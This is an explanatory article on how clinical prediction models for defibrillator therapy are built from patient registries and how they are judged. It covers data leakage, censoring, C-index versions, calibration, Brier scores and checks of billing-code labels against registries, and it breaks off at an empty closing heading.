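# Machine-learning classifiers trained on patient registries: their reliability and the validation they need before clinical use

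## How a patient registry becomes a classifier for clinical decisions

A patient registry is an organised collection of records on people who share a disease, a procedure or an implanted device, entered by staff who follow set definitions. A medical classifier is a computer program that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of an event, such as a dangerous heart rhythm within five years. Researchers build one by giving a statistical or machine-learning method the records of many past patients, together with what later happened to each. The method searches for the combination of facts that best separates the patients who had the event from those who did not, a process called training. Researchers hope doctors will use the result to choose treatments for new patients.

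Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and note that, across medicine, very few reach routine use. They blame small samples, incomplete reporting, unclear links to any clinical decision and, above all, a lack of fair testing in the patients each model was intended for. Much can also go wrong before testing begins, as data from hospital visits are turned into a model's predictions. The implantable defibrillator is a useful example because the device that treats the patient often also records the outcome that the model is supposed to predict.

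### The implantable defibrillator

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a battery-powered generator placed under the skin or muscle of the chest, usually with a wire running through a vein into the right ventricle, one of the heart's two lower chambers. It monitors the heartbeat for ventricular tachycardia, in which the ventricles beat far too fast, and ventricular fibrillation, in which they quiver and pump almost no blood. Ventricular fibrillation kills the patient within minutes unless something restores the rhythm.

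The device can deliver two therapies. Antitachycardia pacing can interrupt the tachycardia with a short burst of small electrical impulses at a slightly faster rate. A shock is much stronger and uncomfortable, and it resets the whole heart. The device treats these rhythms but doesn't prevent them, so some patients also need drugs (Mitchell, 2025, *Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators (ICD)*). A generator typically lasts five to seven years.

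Doctors program in advance which rhythms the device will treat, based mainly on heart rate. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* (2026) gives one hospital's settings. Between 170 and 200 beats per minute, the device only recorded the rhythm. Above 200, if the rate stayed that high for 30 of the last 40 beats (about nine seconds), it began with pacing. Above 250, it classed the rhythm as fibrillation after eight beats.

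Appropriate therapy means pacing or a shock for a true ventricular arrhythmia. Devices can also deliver unnecessary shocks in response to atrial fibrillation, which starts in the heart's upper chambers, or electrical noise from a broken wire.

Some people who receive an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) have already survived a ventricular arrhythmia. Others have never had one and receive the device because their heart pumps weakly, typically with an ejection fraction (the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat) of 35% or less. Most people in both groups never need the device. Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024), in *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, followed 2,998 recipients at a Copenhagen hospital for a median of just over four years. About one in eight had an appropriate shock, and nearly one in four died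 without any shock. Papa, Chianese and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary trends and outcomes in European ICD recipients*, counted pacing as well as shocks and found that about one in five people who received an ICD between 2014 and 2017 had appropriate therapy within five years.

Patients with weak hearts are at higher risk as a group, but a weak heart is a poor guide to which of them are most at risk. Papa and colleagues also suggest that defibrillators now treat fewer arrhythmias because drugs and treatment of blocked arteries have improved and the devices are set to wait longer before acting. Every recipient still risks infection, wire failure and unnecessary shocks. A reliable prediction could therefore help a doctor decide whether to implant a defibrillator, how closely to follow someone who has one, and whether to replace the generator when its battery runs down.

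### From the hospital visit to the registry

A heart attack has left a hypothetical 63-year-old man with an ejection fraction of 30%. A cardiologist orders an ultrasound scan of his heart and recommends a defibrillator, which he receives a month later. This care leaves records in at least four places, each set up for a different purpose.

| Record | Why it exists | What it holds about him | How it can mislead |
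|---|---|---|---|
| Health record | To run his care, and often to support billing | Notes, test results and drug lists, much of it free text | A blank may mean "absent" or "nobody asked" |
| Billing claim | To get the hospital paid | Dated codes for diagnoses and procedures | A code shows that he had a scan, seldom what the scan found |
| Device log | To let staff check the device and its treatments | Rhythm episodes, electrical tracings and therapies | It starts only at implantation, and its contents depend on the settings |
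| Registry entry | To serve purposes that the organisers stated | The same defined fields for every patient | It omits whatever the organisers did not ask for |

Health records and claims gain an entry only when a patient has contact with the health system, as *Real-World Data* (2024), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains. If a patient faints at home and tells nobody, the faint goes unrecorded. A blood test may be missing because the doctor did not order it, the patient skipped it, or the laboratory ran it but the result was lost between computer systems. A doctor's decision not to order a test is also informative, since doctors tend to test the people they worry about. Doctors may use the same term differently. *Data Sources for Registries*, a chapter hosted by the health-data company OM1, gives the example of bacterial pneumonia, which one physician records after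 an examination and another only after a laboratory confirms it.

Registries try to avoid this problem. *Registries for Evaluating Patient Outcomes* (Gliklich, Leavy and Dreyer, 2020) defines a registry as an organised system that collects uniform data on a defined population, to evaluate specified outcomes and for a stated purpose. The organisers typically decide on that purpose before they collect any data, and they leave treatment to the doctor and patient. In Denmark's national registry of pacemakers and defibrillators, the treating specialist or a device technician enters the details at implantation and adds to them at clinic visits and when the device transmits data from the patient's home. Registries overlap with the other sources, since many import claims, health records or device data.

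Errors can also enter here when a technician ticks the wrong box or when enrolment skews the whole collection. The FDA's *Real-World Data* (2023), a companion guidance on registries, warns that people with severe disease may be more or less likely to enrol than people with mild disease, and that those who drop out may differ from those who stay. Defibrillator registries include only patients who received a defibrillator, not those whom doctors considered and turned down. This is a problem for any model meant to help choose who should get one.

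Years later, a research team asks whether anyone could have foreseen the man's first shock. Their study is retrospective because the hospital collected the data before the team asked the question. This is true even where staff filled in the registry prospectively, visit by visit, as they do in Denmark. The team cannot go back and order a scan that nobody thought of at the time. If the organisers built the registry to track device failures, it may describe his device's wires in detail but include little about his kidneys.

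### From the registry entry to a training row

To train a classifier, developers represent each patient as one row of a table, which requires choosing how to fill every cell. Most columns hold predictors, such as age or ejection fraction. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict.

Building a classifier from a registry requires deciding how to handle missing values. *Machine Learning-Based Risk Stratification for Sudden Cardiac Death* (Ivandic, Pervan and colleagues, 2025) used the records of 614 patients at a Zagreb hospital. For several variables, it replaced blanks with zero, on the assumption that an undocumented condition was absent. Information on diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) was missing for about a fifth of patients, so a patient who took them but had an incomplete drug list would be counted as not taking them. The paper names this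 as a key limitation.

A subtler choice is time zero, the moment at which the model makes its prediction. Only information available by then may serve as a predictor. Using later information is called data leakage, and it can make a model look better in testing than it will be in use. The Zagreb team wanted to help doctors choose whom to implant, which puts time zero before the operation. Yet one of their predictors was the number of months from implantation to death, transplant or the end of data collection. A cardiologist deciding whether to implant a device in the 63-year-old man could not know this number. The team kept it because they thought it important for clinical interpretation.

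*Prediction of appropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy using machine learning* (Chiba, Wegner and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a Berlin model meant for follow-up after implantation, when newer readings can legitimately be used. For patients who had an event, the team used the heart tracing and device measurements recorded immediately before it, and for everyone else the most recent ones available. But at an ordinary clinic visit, nobody knows which reading will be the last before an arrhythmia. For one predictor, short runs of tachycardia that stop by themselves, the team did leave out the final 30 days before therapy.

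The label needs just as much care. In Berlin, specialists reviewed the tracings stored in the device to decide whether each therapy was appropriate. Expert review that follows set rules is called adjudication. Studies still define the event differently. If pacing alone ended the man's tachycardia, he would count as having had the event in Berlin, where the label covered pacing and shocks, but not in the Copenhagen study, where the main outcome was a shock.

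Device settings also affect the label. Kleemann, Strauss and colleagues (2019) report in *Contemporary benefit-harm profile over two decades in primary prophylactic ICD-therapy* that their clinic's devices treated tachycardia between 167 and 200 beats per minute until 2005. After that, new devices in patients with no previous arrhythmia were initially set only to record it. The same rhythm at 180 beats per minute could therefore produce a "yes" label in 2004 and a "no" in 2006. Whether a label matches what happened to the patient is another large problem.

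Follow-up in the Copenhagen study ended in June 2021, so a patient who received an implant in December 2020 was followed for about six months. Statisticians call it censoring when observation ends before the event has been seen. Recording such a patient simply as "no shock" wrongly implies that they will never have one, when they just hadn't had one by the end of follow-up.

Death needs different handling because it is a competing risk, an event that rules out the one the model predicts. A patient who dies of cancer, for example, can no longer have an arrhythmia. An analyst who treats patients who died as if they had left the study will overstate how many patients go on to have a shock. Deaths can also be hard to confirm. OM1 notes that the US National Death Index can lag by 12 to 18 months or more, and that absence from it does not prove a person is alive.

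### From the training row to a predicted risk

Suppose the trained model gives the man a 12% risk of appropriate therapy within five years. If the estimate is right, about 12 of every 100 patients like him will receive appropriate therapy in that time. The estimate may be wrong, for example, because of overfitting, which means the model has learned quirks of its training patients that are not found in other patients.

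Internal validation tests for this with patients from the same source as the training data, for example by testing on each part of the records in turn after training on the rest. External validation tests the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place, period or setting. Collins and colleagues dislike the word "validated" because readers can mistake it for approval, even though a validation study may find that the model performs badly. Performance also varies between hospitals and over time, so a single test cannot establish how well a model will perform elsewhere or later.

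What such a test should measure depends on which of three questions it is meant to answer. Discrimination is how well the classifier ranks patients, giving higher predicted risks to those who have the event than to those who do not. Researchers usually report it as a C-index, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match what happens, so that among patients given a 12% risk, about 12% have the event. A classifier can easily discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. Doubling every patient's predicted risk, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged but turns a 12% risk into 24%.

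The remaining question is clinical usefulness, which is whether doctors make better decisions with the model than without it. A model can do well on the other two questions and still not be useful. If the man's cardiologist would recommend the same treatment at 5% as at 25%, even a perfectly accurate estimate of 12% would not change the recommendation.

### From a predicted risk to a decision

To use a probability, a doctor needs a decision threshold, the risk at or above which she would act. The threshold divides patients into flagged and unflagged, and four terms describe how well that division works.

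In a hypothetical group of 1,000 recipients, 120 will need appropriate therapy, and a model flags 90 of them. Its sensitivity, the share of patients needing therapy whom it flags, is 75%. It correctly leaves 660 of the other 880 unflagged, so its specificity is also 75%. The doctor, however, sees only whether a patient was flagged. Of the 310 flagged patients, 90 will need therapy, which gives a positive predictive value of 29%. Of the 690 unflagged patients, 660 will not need it, which gives a negative predictive value of 96%.

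That 96% is only 8 percentage points higher than the event-free rate in the whole group, which is 88%. The model also misses 30 people who will have a ventricular arrhythmia. That may be tolerable if the flag is only used to choose who gets an extra clinic visit, but some of the 30 could die if it is used to choose who goes without a defibrillator. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which decision analysts weigh in a measure called net benefit.

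Predictive values also do not transfer well between hospitals. If the same model is used at a hospital where only 40 in 1,000 recipients will need therapy, its positive predictive value drops from 29% to 11%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay at 75%.

Six years later, the imaginary patient is 69, his battery is nearly flat, his device has never treated an arrhythmia, and a model puts his risk at 4%. Before his cardiologist uses that number to help decide whether to replace the generator, she needs to know which outcome it refers to (a shock, any therapy, or death) and over what period, since 4% in the next year is a much higher risk than 4% over the life of a new generator. She also needs to know the model's time zero, because a model built to predict from the first implantation doesn't account for his six years without a treated arrhythmia. She should check that every input the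 model requires is available today, and that the model has been tested, unchanged, on patients like him at hospitals that program their devices as hers does, and predicted about as many events as occurred. Finally, she needs evidence that patients like him do no worse without a new generator, because a low predicted risk does not by itself justify leaving the old one unreplaced.

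## What the C-index measures and what it leaves out

Most studies that predict when patients will have an event judge their models mainly by the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly. The C-index measures only discrimination, so the cardiologist with the 69-year-old patient could use it to learn how well the model sorts similar patients by risk, but not whether this patient's predicted risk of 4% should have been 8%.

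### Counting pairs of patients

Suppose a model has predicted the risk of appropriate therapy within five years for five defibrillator recipients.

| Patient | What happened | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | Therapy at year 1 | 40% |
| B | Therapy at year 2 | 20% |
| C | No therapy by year 3, when follow-up ended | 30% |
| D | Therapy at year 4 | 10% |
| E | No therapy by year 5, when follow-up ended | 5% |

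Five patients form ten pairs. A pair is comparable if the records show which patient had therapy first. A had it before the others, which gives four comparable pairs. B had it while C, D and E were still free of it, which gives three more. D had it before E, which gives one more. The other two pairs, C with D and C with E, are not comparable because nobody knows what happened to C after year 3.

A comparable pair is concordant if the patient who had therapy first also had the higher predicted risk. Seven of the eight pairs pass. The exception is B and C: B had therapy at year 2 and C was still free of it at year 3, yet the model put C's risk higher. The C-index is therefore 7/8, or 0.875. In general:

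C-index = (concordant pairs + half of the pairs with equal predictions) ÷ comparable pairs

This version is called Harrell's C-index, after the statistician Frank Harrell, who proposed it with colleagues in 1982. Some software leaves out the half credit for equal predictions.

When the outcome is yes or no, timing doesn't matter, and each pair consists of one patient with the event and one without. The C-index then equals the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They tested ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on 894 women. Of these, 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one, which makes 199,640 pairs. The AUROC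 was 0.91, so in about 91% of those pairs the woman with cancer had the higher predicted probability.

### Calibration

Halving every risk in the table of five patients leaves the C-index at 0.875, because each pair keeps its order. But the expected number of events, which is the sum of the predicted risks, falls from 1.05 to 0.525. Three of the five patients had therapy, so the original predictions were too low and the halved ones are worse.

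Calibration measures pick up this kind of error. Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be true | Measure | ADNEX result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the event | O:E ratio (ideally 1) or calibration intercept (ideally 0) | O:E ratio 1.23, intercept 0.81 |
| Weak | In addition, predictions are neither too extreme nor too bunched together | Calibration slope (ideally 1) | 0.93 |
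| Moderate | Among patients given a risk of 12%, 12% have the event, and likewise for every other risk | Calibration curve | Observed risk above predicted risk almost throughout |
| Strong | The same holds for every combination of predictor values | No full test in practice; curves for subgroups go part of the way | Curves drawn by menopausal status |

An O:E ratio of 1.23 means that 434 women had cancer, while the predicted risks added up to about 353 cases. ADNEX ranked these women by risk very well but, on average, underestimated that risk.

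The intercept measures the same error on the log-odds scale. To get the slope, an analyst regresses the actual outcomes on the log-odds of the predicted risks. A slope below 1 means that the high predictions were too high and the low ones too low, which is a common sign of overfitting.

Good average calibration can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk for half its patients, whose true risk is 7%, and a 22% risk for the other half, whose true risk is 17%. The O:E ratio is 1, yet anyone using the model to decide who can safely go without a new generator would rely on the low predictions, which are less than a third of the true risk. A calibration curve, which plots observed against predicted risk across the range, would show these errors.

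In at least one field, models often rank patients well but are poorly calibrated. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (Ghawami, 2026) audited models that predict cancer survival from microscope images and genetic data. For gliomas, a type of brain tumour, the MCAT model had a C-index of 0.817, but a statistical test rejected its calibration in all five held-out portions of the data. The audit's method may explain part of that failure, because Ghawami had only a risk score and had to reconstruct survival probabilities from it. More direct evidence comes from three models that Ghawami trained on 1,004 breast cancer patients, for which 12 of 15 tests rejected calibration.

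With so few deaths in each portion, the test rejects even a well-calibrated model about 20% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Across all 290 tests in the audit, that would produce about 58 false alarms, but Ghawami counted 166 rejections, so the overall finding holds. A rejection also doesn't show how large the error is or in which direction it runs. Van Calster and colleagues call this family of tests outdated and prefer the curve, both for that reason and because the tests can pass a bad model in a small study or reject a good one over a trivial discrepancy in a very large study.

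Developers can also improve one of these properties without much changing the other. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, reweighted the training data for models of recurrence after liver surgery. Calibration improved in most settings, but discrimination hardly changed.

### The Brier score and proper measures

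The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration in one number. For each patient, take the predicted probability, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and square the result. The Brier score is the average over all patients:

Brier score = average of (predicted probability − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, but what counts as a good score depends on how common the event is. A model that gives every patient the average risk, p, scores p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when a tenth do. A score of 0.09 is therefore much better than this baseline in the first case but no better in the second. The scaled Brier score adjusts for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the baseline, so 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average risk and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

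The Brier score's main attraction is that it is a proper measure. On average, no predictions score better than the true probabilities, so a developer who wants the best score should try to predict those. For patients whose true risk is 12%, predicting 12% gives an expected Brier score of 0.106, predicting 6% gives 0.109, and predicting 24% gives 0.120.

The AUROC is only semi-proper, meaning that the true probabilities get the best expected result, but so do any other numbers that rank patients in the same order, such as the true probabilities divided by two. Accuracy, the share of patients a model classifies correctly, is usually improper. In the earlier example of 1,000 recipients, the model classified 750 correctly, while a rule that flags nobody would classify 880 correctly.

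When the prediction is a risk by a fixed date, the C-index is also not proper, as *The C-index Multiverse* (Sierra, McLean and colleagues, 2025) notes. This means that a wrong model can score better than the correct one. In an invented example, patient X has a 30% risk of therapy within five years, all of it in the first year, and patient Y has a 35% risk, all of it in the fifth. A model with the correct five-year risks ranks Y higher. But X has therapy first 30% of the time, while Y has it first only 24.5% of the time (35% of the 70% of cases in which X has none). A model that wrongly ranks X higher is therefore right in 55% of comparable pairs and gets the better C-index. An AUROC for whether patients had therapy within five years would favour the correct model.

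### Patients whose follow-up ends early

Knowing what happened to patient C after follow-up ended could change the C-index. If C had received therapy six months later, nine of ten pairs would have been concordant and the C-index would have been 0.90. If C had gone past year 5 without therapy, the model's ranking of C above D would have been wrong and the C-index would have been 7/9, or 0.78. Harrell's version leaves out pairs whose order is unknown because follow-up ended too soon, so its value depends partly on when a study stopped and who dropped out.

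Uno's C-index is meant to correct for this by giving more weight to pairs in which the first event came late, when fewer patients were still under observation. Of the five patients, three were still being followed at year 3, when one left, so the estimated chance of remaining under observation beyond that point is two-thirds. Both members of a pair have to remain, so the pair of D and E gets a weight of 1 ÷ (2/3)², or 2.25, while the other pairs keep a weight of 1. Uno's C-index is then 8.25/9.25, or 0.89.

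These weights can become very large when few patients are still being followed, so Uno's method calls for a cut-off time. Some software applies no cut-off unless the user sets one. Sierra and colleagues compared ten functions for computing the C-index, using five models and the records of 1,937 breast cancer patients. A neural network called DeepHit consistently came first on the version that compares patients' predicted survival at the time of the earlier event, but it came last on Harrell's and Uno's versions. With a cut-off of ten years, Harrell's and Uno's versions mostly agreed. One package reports the larger of C and 1 − C, so a model with a C-index of 0.3, which ranks most pairs of patients in the wrong order, appears to score 0.7. Papers that report a C-index should name the version, cut-off and software, because these can change which model scores highest.

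How far any correction works depends on why patients leave. Statisticians distinguish three situations:

- **Random censoring.** Leaving has nothing to do with risk, as when a study ends on a fixed date.
- **Independent censoring.** Leaving is related to risk only through facts that the model has. Older recipients may drop out more often, for example, but those who leave have the same outlook as others of their age who stay.
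- **Dependent censoring.** Leaving is related to risk in ways the data do not capture, as when recipients transfer to another hospital because their hearts are getting worse and no column in the table records it.

Uno's C-index handles random censoring. It can also handle independent censoring if the analyst calculates the weights from the right patient characteristics. No commonly used version of the C-index handles dependent censoring, and analysts cannot tell from the data alone whether censoring is dependent.

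Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured the effect of dependent censoring using simulated patients, whose true event times they knew. In each of 100 runs, they created 10,000 patients, censored roughly 70% of them, and fitted a Cox model, the standard regression for this kind of data. The model's ranking of patients worsened only slightly, with the true C-index falling from 0.634 under random and independent censoring to 0.609 under the strongest dependent censoring. Its probabilities became much worse, with the true Brier score, averaged over the follow-up period, rising from 0.090 to 0.245.

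An analyst with real data would see only estimates from the patients who remained, not these true values. As censoring became more dependent, the estimates drifted further from the truth, and some improved while the model got worse. *The C-index illusion* (da Silva and Alvares, 2026) reran the experiment and found that the choice of software affected the results here too. With moderately dependent censoring, Uno's C-index was off by 0.135 in one package and 0.066 in another.

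Lillelund and colleagues conclude from this that a measure should not need stronger assumptions about censoring than the model it tests. If a team builds a model to handle dependent censoring and then tests it with a measure that assumes there is none, the test may fail to show the model's advantage. They consider the objection that when two models are tested on the same patients, any bias affects both, so the comparison is still valid. They reply that the bias may differ if the models make different assumptions. The objection is stronger for two ordinary models that make the same assumptions, but even then a doctor can't use the comparison to judge how good one model is on its own.

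### Deaths from other causes

Treating deaths as censoring overstates risk because the Kaplan–Meier method, the usual way to estimate risk over time, assumes that censored patients go on to have events at the same rate as those still being followed.

Suppose 100 people receive defibrillators, 20 die of other causes in the first year without needing therapy, and 8 of the remaining 80 have therapy in the second year. The two-year risk of therapy is 8%. An analyst who treats the deaths as censored gets 8 out of 80, or 10%.

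The gap can be of similar size in real data. Da Silva and Alvares examined 6,457 loans made between individuals, where early repayment rules out default just as death rules out an arrhythmia. Treating early repayment as censoring raised the estimated one-year risk of default from 20.0% to 22.2%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for the safest loans and 3.9 for the riskiest.

This also distorts tests of calibration. A model that correctly predicted a 20.0% risk would appear to have an O:E ratio of 1.11, and someone might then wrongly raise its predictions. The same mistake can occur in defibrillator studies, since almost twice as many recipients in the Copenhagen study died without a shock as received an appropriate one.

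Both measures have versions for competing risks, and *Modelling in-hospital length of stay* gives the formulas. The Brier score counts the outcome as 1 only if the predicted event has happened, so a patient who died of something else counts as 0. The C-index keeps such patients in the comparison, where they should rank below anyone who had the event. If patient C had died at year 3, C and D would become a comparable pair. The model ranked them the wrong way round, so the C-index would be 7/9, or 0.78.

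### What published studies report

Lillelund and colleagues also reviewed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 that trained models on time-to-event data. Of these, 62 reported Harrell's C-index and seven reported Uno's. Thirty-six reported some form of Brier score, and ten reported a formal test of calibration.

They judged that about 72% of the papers had not evaluated their models properly. To pass, a paper had to use measures that suited its stated aim and to state, justify or correct for its assumptions about censoring, so the 72% includes papers that met only one of these conditions. The grading was somewhat uneven. One paper passed after using Harrell's C-index for a ranking task, while others that did much the same were graded only "partially". The search also favoured machine-learning papers over traditional biostatistics. The exact percentage deserves little weight, but the counts of what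 the papers reported are harder to dispute.

Da Silva and Alvares examined whether any of this changes how real models are judged. They rebuilt the models from three published studies outside medicine, on failing hard drives, loan defaults and people who stop using online question-and-answer sites, and tested five hypotheses they had fixed in advance.

The results did not establish that the C-index and the Brier score rank models differently, which was the most important hypothesis for anyone choosing between models. The two measures agreed completely for the hard drives and the websites. They disagreed for the loans, where the model with the slightly higher C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse Brier score (0.547 against 0.481), but two models are too few to distinguish a real reversal from chance. Both Brier scores were also much worse than the roughly 0.25 that a constant prediction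 of 50% would score, so neither model's probabilities look usable.

They also expected the hard-drive model to depend heavily on a single measurement. It did not, although removing three related measures of age and use at once lowered its C-index by 0.09.

The other three hypotheses found support, with reservations:

- **Calibration.** The hard-drive model had a C-index of 0.96 but failed a calibration test. It predicted that 3.1% of drives would fail within a year, and 4.3% did. This was on the same drives used to fit the model, so it is not a test on new data.
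- **Competing risks.** The inflated default risk passed the threshold they had set, but only just. They had required the effect in three of five loan grades and then found that the data had seven. Under a proportional reading of their rule, this hypothesis fails.
- **Distant predictions.** One website model's Brier score worsened from 0.163 at one year to 0.194 at three. A simple prediction of the average risk worsened just as much, so the model had not lost ground.

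This supports a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a model with an excellent C-index can still give noticeably inaccurate probabilities, but not that choosing models by C-index usually picks the wrong one.

### Why no C-index is high enough

*Limited clinical utility of a machine learning revision prediction model*, a paper on predicting repeat hip surgery from a national registry, states that most clinically useful models have a C-index between 0.65 and 0.8. Even if so, a model in that range isn't necessarily useful. Van Calster and colleagues reject all such cut-offs because discrimination doesn't account for the harm each kind of mistake causes.

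Halving the predictions for the five patients leaves the C-index at 0.875 but changes which patients a doctor would act on. If the doctor acts on any risk of 18% or more, the original predictions lead to action on A, B and C. With the halved predictions, the doctor acts only on A and misses B, who needs therapy at year 2.

A high C-index can also reflect an easy set of patients rather than a good model. When da Silva and Alvares first rebuilt the hard-drive model, they included every drive and got a C-index of 0.981. Removing running hours as an input cut it by 0.28, so the model had mostly learned that old drives fail. The original study had kept failed drives of all ages but only healthy drives more than seven years old. This made the comparison harder in one way but easier in another, because any younger drive in the data had to have failed. For similar reasons, Van Calster and colleagues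 advise against comparing two models' results from different groups of patients.

### The case for measuring discrimination

The C-index is still useful for measuring how well a model ranks patients. A clinic with 50 extra appointments for the patients at highest risk needs only a good ranking. Discrimination also matters when doctors need the probabilities themselves. A model that gave every recipient the average risk of 12% would be perfectly calibrated on average, but its C-index would be 0.5 and no doctor could use it to tell patients apart. Developers can often correct poor calibration with a simple rescaling, while correcting poor ranking usually requires better predictors.

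When events are rare, a model can have a high AUROC even though most of the patients it flags never have the event. Some researchers argue that this makes the AUROC misleading, but Van Calster and colleagues disagree. In the earlier example, the model's positive predictive value fell to 11% at a hospital where fewer recipients needed therapy, but its sensitivity and specificity did not change. If they stay the same at every threshold, the AUROC does too. The model still separates recipients who need therapy from those who don't just as well, which is all the AUROC is supposed to measure. Whether a positive predictive value of 11% is good enough depends on what the doctor would do to the people flagged.

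The usual alternative for rare events is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. This area changes with the frequency of the event and does not count true negatives, the patients a model correctly predicts will not have the event. Those patients matter a great deal when the treatment can cause harm, as a defibrillator can.

Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 measures. They asked whether each was proper and whether it assessed only statistical performance or only the consequences of decisions, rather than mixing the two. In the journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), 17 measures met both conditions and 14 met one. The F1 score, a popular measure that combines positive predictive value and sensitivity, met neither.

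The review recommends that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The last plot shows whether the two groups overlap and whether the model gives nearly everyone the same predicted risk. The review covers yes-or-no outcomes, but its authors expect many of the principles to hold for time-to-event data.

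All of these results are unreliable in small samples. The review cites early guidance that the smaller outcome group should include at least 100 to 200 patients. If one in eight recipients has an appropriate shock, as in Copenhagen, testing a model requires roughly 800 to 1,600 people.

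## Checks of outcome labels against better evidence

The AUROC, the calibration curve and the Brier score all compare a model's predictions with the label, whether or not the label is correct. If a hospital bills for a stroke that its patient never had, a model that correctly gave the patient a low risk will score worse. Researchers can find out how often labels are wrong by checking them against a more reliable source for the same patients, such as an expert review of their medical records or an autopsy.

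### Billing codes and a heart-device registry

Faridi, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Claims Data to Stroke and Bleeding*, checked hospital bills against registry records for 71,043 Americans aged 65 or over who had received a left atrial appendage occluder. This device plugs a pouch in the heart where clots tend to form in people with atrial fibrillation. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, requires hospitals that implant the device to take part in the national registry. Staff at 671 sites reviewed medical records and reported strokes and major bleeds at set intervals for up to two years. An algorithm then applied the registry's definitions to these reports, and reviewers checked some events by hand.

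The team linked the registry to Medicare claims from 2016 to 2021. A claim matched a registry event if it was for a hospital stay within 14 days of the event and listed that event as the main diagnosis. The registry served as the reference, so sensitivity is the share of registry events that also appeared in claims, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of events in claims that also appeared in the registry.

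| Event | In registry | In claims | In both | Sensitivity | PPV | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic stroke (blocked artery) | 998 | 1,201 | 607 | 60.8% | 50.5% | 0.55 |
| Haemorrhagic stroke (burst artery) | 241 | 204 | 103 | 42.7% | 50.5% | 0.46 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 3,739 | 5,188 | 2,089 | 55.9% | 40.3% | 0.43 |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 555 | 907 | 345 | 62.2% | 38.0% | 0.47 |
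| Other major bleeding | 967 | 1,974 | 197 | 20.4% | 10.0% | 0.12 |

Kappa measures how far two sources agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For ischaemic stroke, the claims and the registry agreed on 98.62% of entries. But strokes are so rare that two sources recording them at random would agree on 96.96%. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore 1.66 ÷ 3.04, or 0.55. The team calls this moderate.

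Despite these errors, the two-year rate of all strokes did not differ significantly between the claims and the registry, because the strokes missing from the claims roughly cancelled out the surplus ones. A health agency that only wants to count strokes could accept that, but a classifier learns from which patients had a stroke, so both kinds of error mislabel its training data. For other major bleeding, even the total was wrong. The two-year rate was 3.1% in the claims and 1.5% in the registry, so a model calibrated to claims would predict about twice as many of these bleeds as the registry recorded.

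When Faridi and colleagues also counted strokes listed as secondary diagnoses, sensitivity for ischaemic stroke rose from 61% to 70%, but PPV fell from 51% to 45%. Changing the 14-day window to 7 or 30 days made little difference.

The registry also misses events. Claims for ischaemic stroke matched a registry entry 56% of the time when they came from the hospital that had implanted the device and 40% of the time when they came from other hospitals, perhaps because staff do not always hear about strokes treated elsewhere. Smaller US studies that checked stroke codes against patients' charts found PPVs of 72% to 100%, so some of the claims counted as false positives were probably real strokes. The team argues that the sensitivities would hardly change, because the claims lacked many events that the registry did have.

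Deaths matched far better, with a kappa of 0.96. Whether someone has died is much easier to establish than why.

### Bleeding records in a British trial

A British comparison of different sources found a similar level of agreement. ASCEND was a trial of aspirin in 15,480 people with diabetes, who reported bleeds by questionnaire every six months. Clinicians who did not know which patients were taking aspirin reviewed more than 90% of the trial's outcomes. *Reliability of major bleeding events in UK routine data* (Harper, Mafham and colleagues, 2023) compared the results with national hospital and death records. Both sources recorded a major bleed in 318 people. Another 281 people had one only in the routine records, and 241 only in the trial's. The kappa was 0.53.

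The team traced the causes of many of the disagreements. Of the 241 people whose bleeds were missing from the routine data, 74 had a bleeding code that did not meet the rule for a major bleed, 93 had been in hospital around that time but had no bleeding code, and 74 had no hospital record at all. Of the 281 people whose bleeds were missing from the trial's data, 223 had not reported any hospital stay within 90 days of the bleed, and only 11 had reported a bleed that clinicians reviewed and rejected. Most of these disagreements arose because one source had no record of the event, rather than because clinicians overruled a code.

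Even so, the trial's conclusion would have been much the same with either source. Aspirin raised the rate of major bleeding by 29% according to the reviewed events and by 21% according to the routine records, a difference well within chance. Randomisation makes label errors about equally common in the aspirin and placebo groups, so a comparison of the groups can stay reliable despite many errors. Nothing ensures that errors are equally common among the patients a classifier ranks high and those it ranks low, so a source that is good enough for a trial may still be a poor source of labels.

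The rule for turning codes into labels also mattered. The team wrote 15 versions and chose one before they knew who had taken aspirin. The chosen rule generally required that bleeding be the main diagnosis and that the patient stay overnight. If they had counted every bleeding code as a major bleed, aspirin would have appeared to increase major bleeds by only 5%, and they would have missed the harm.

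### What experts confirm and reject

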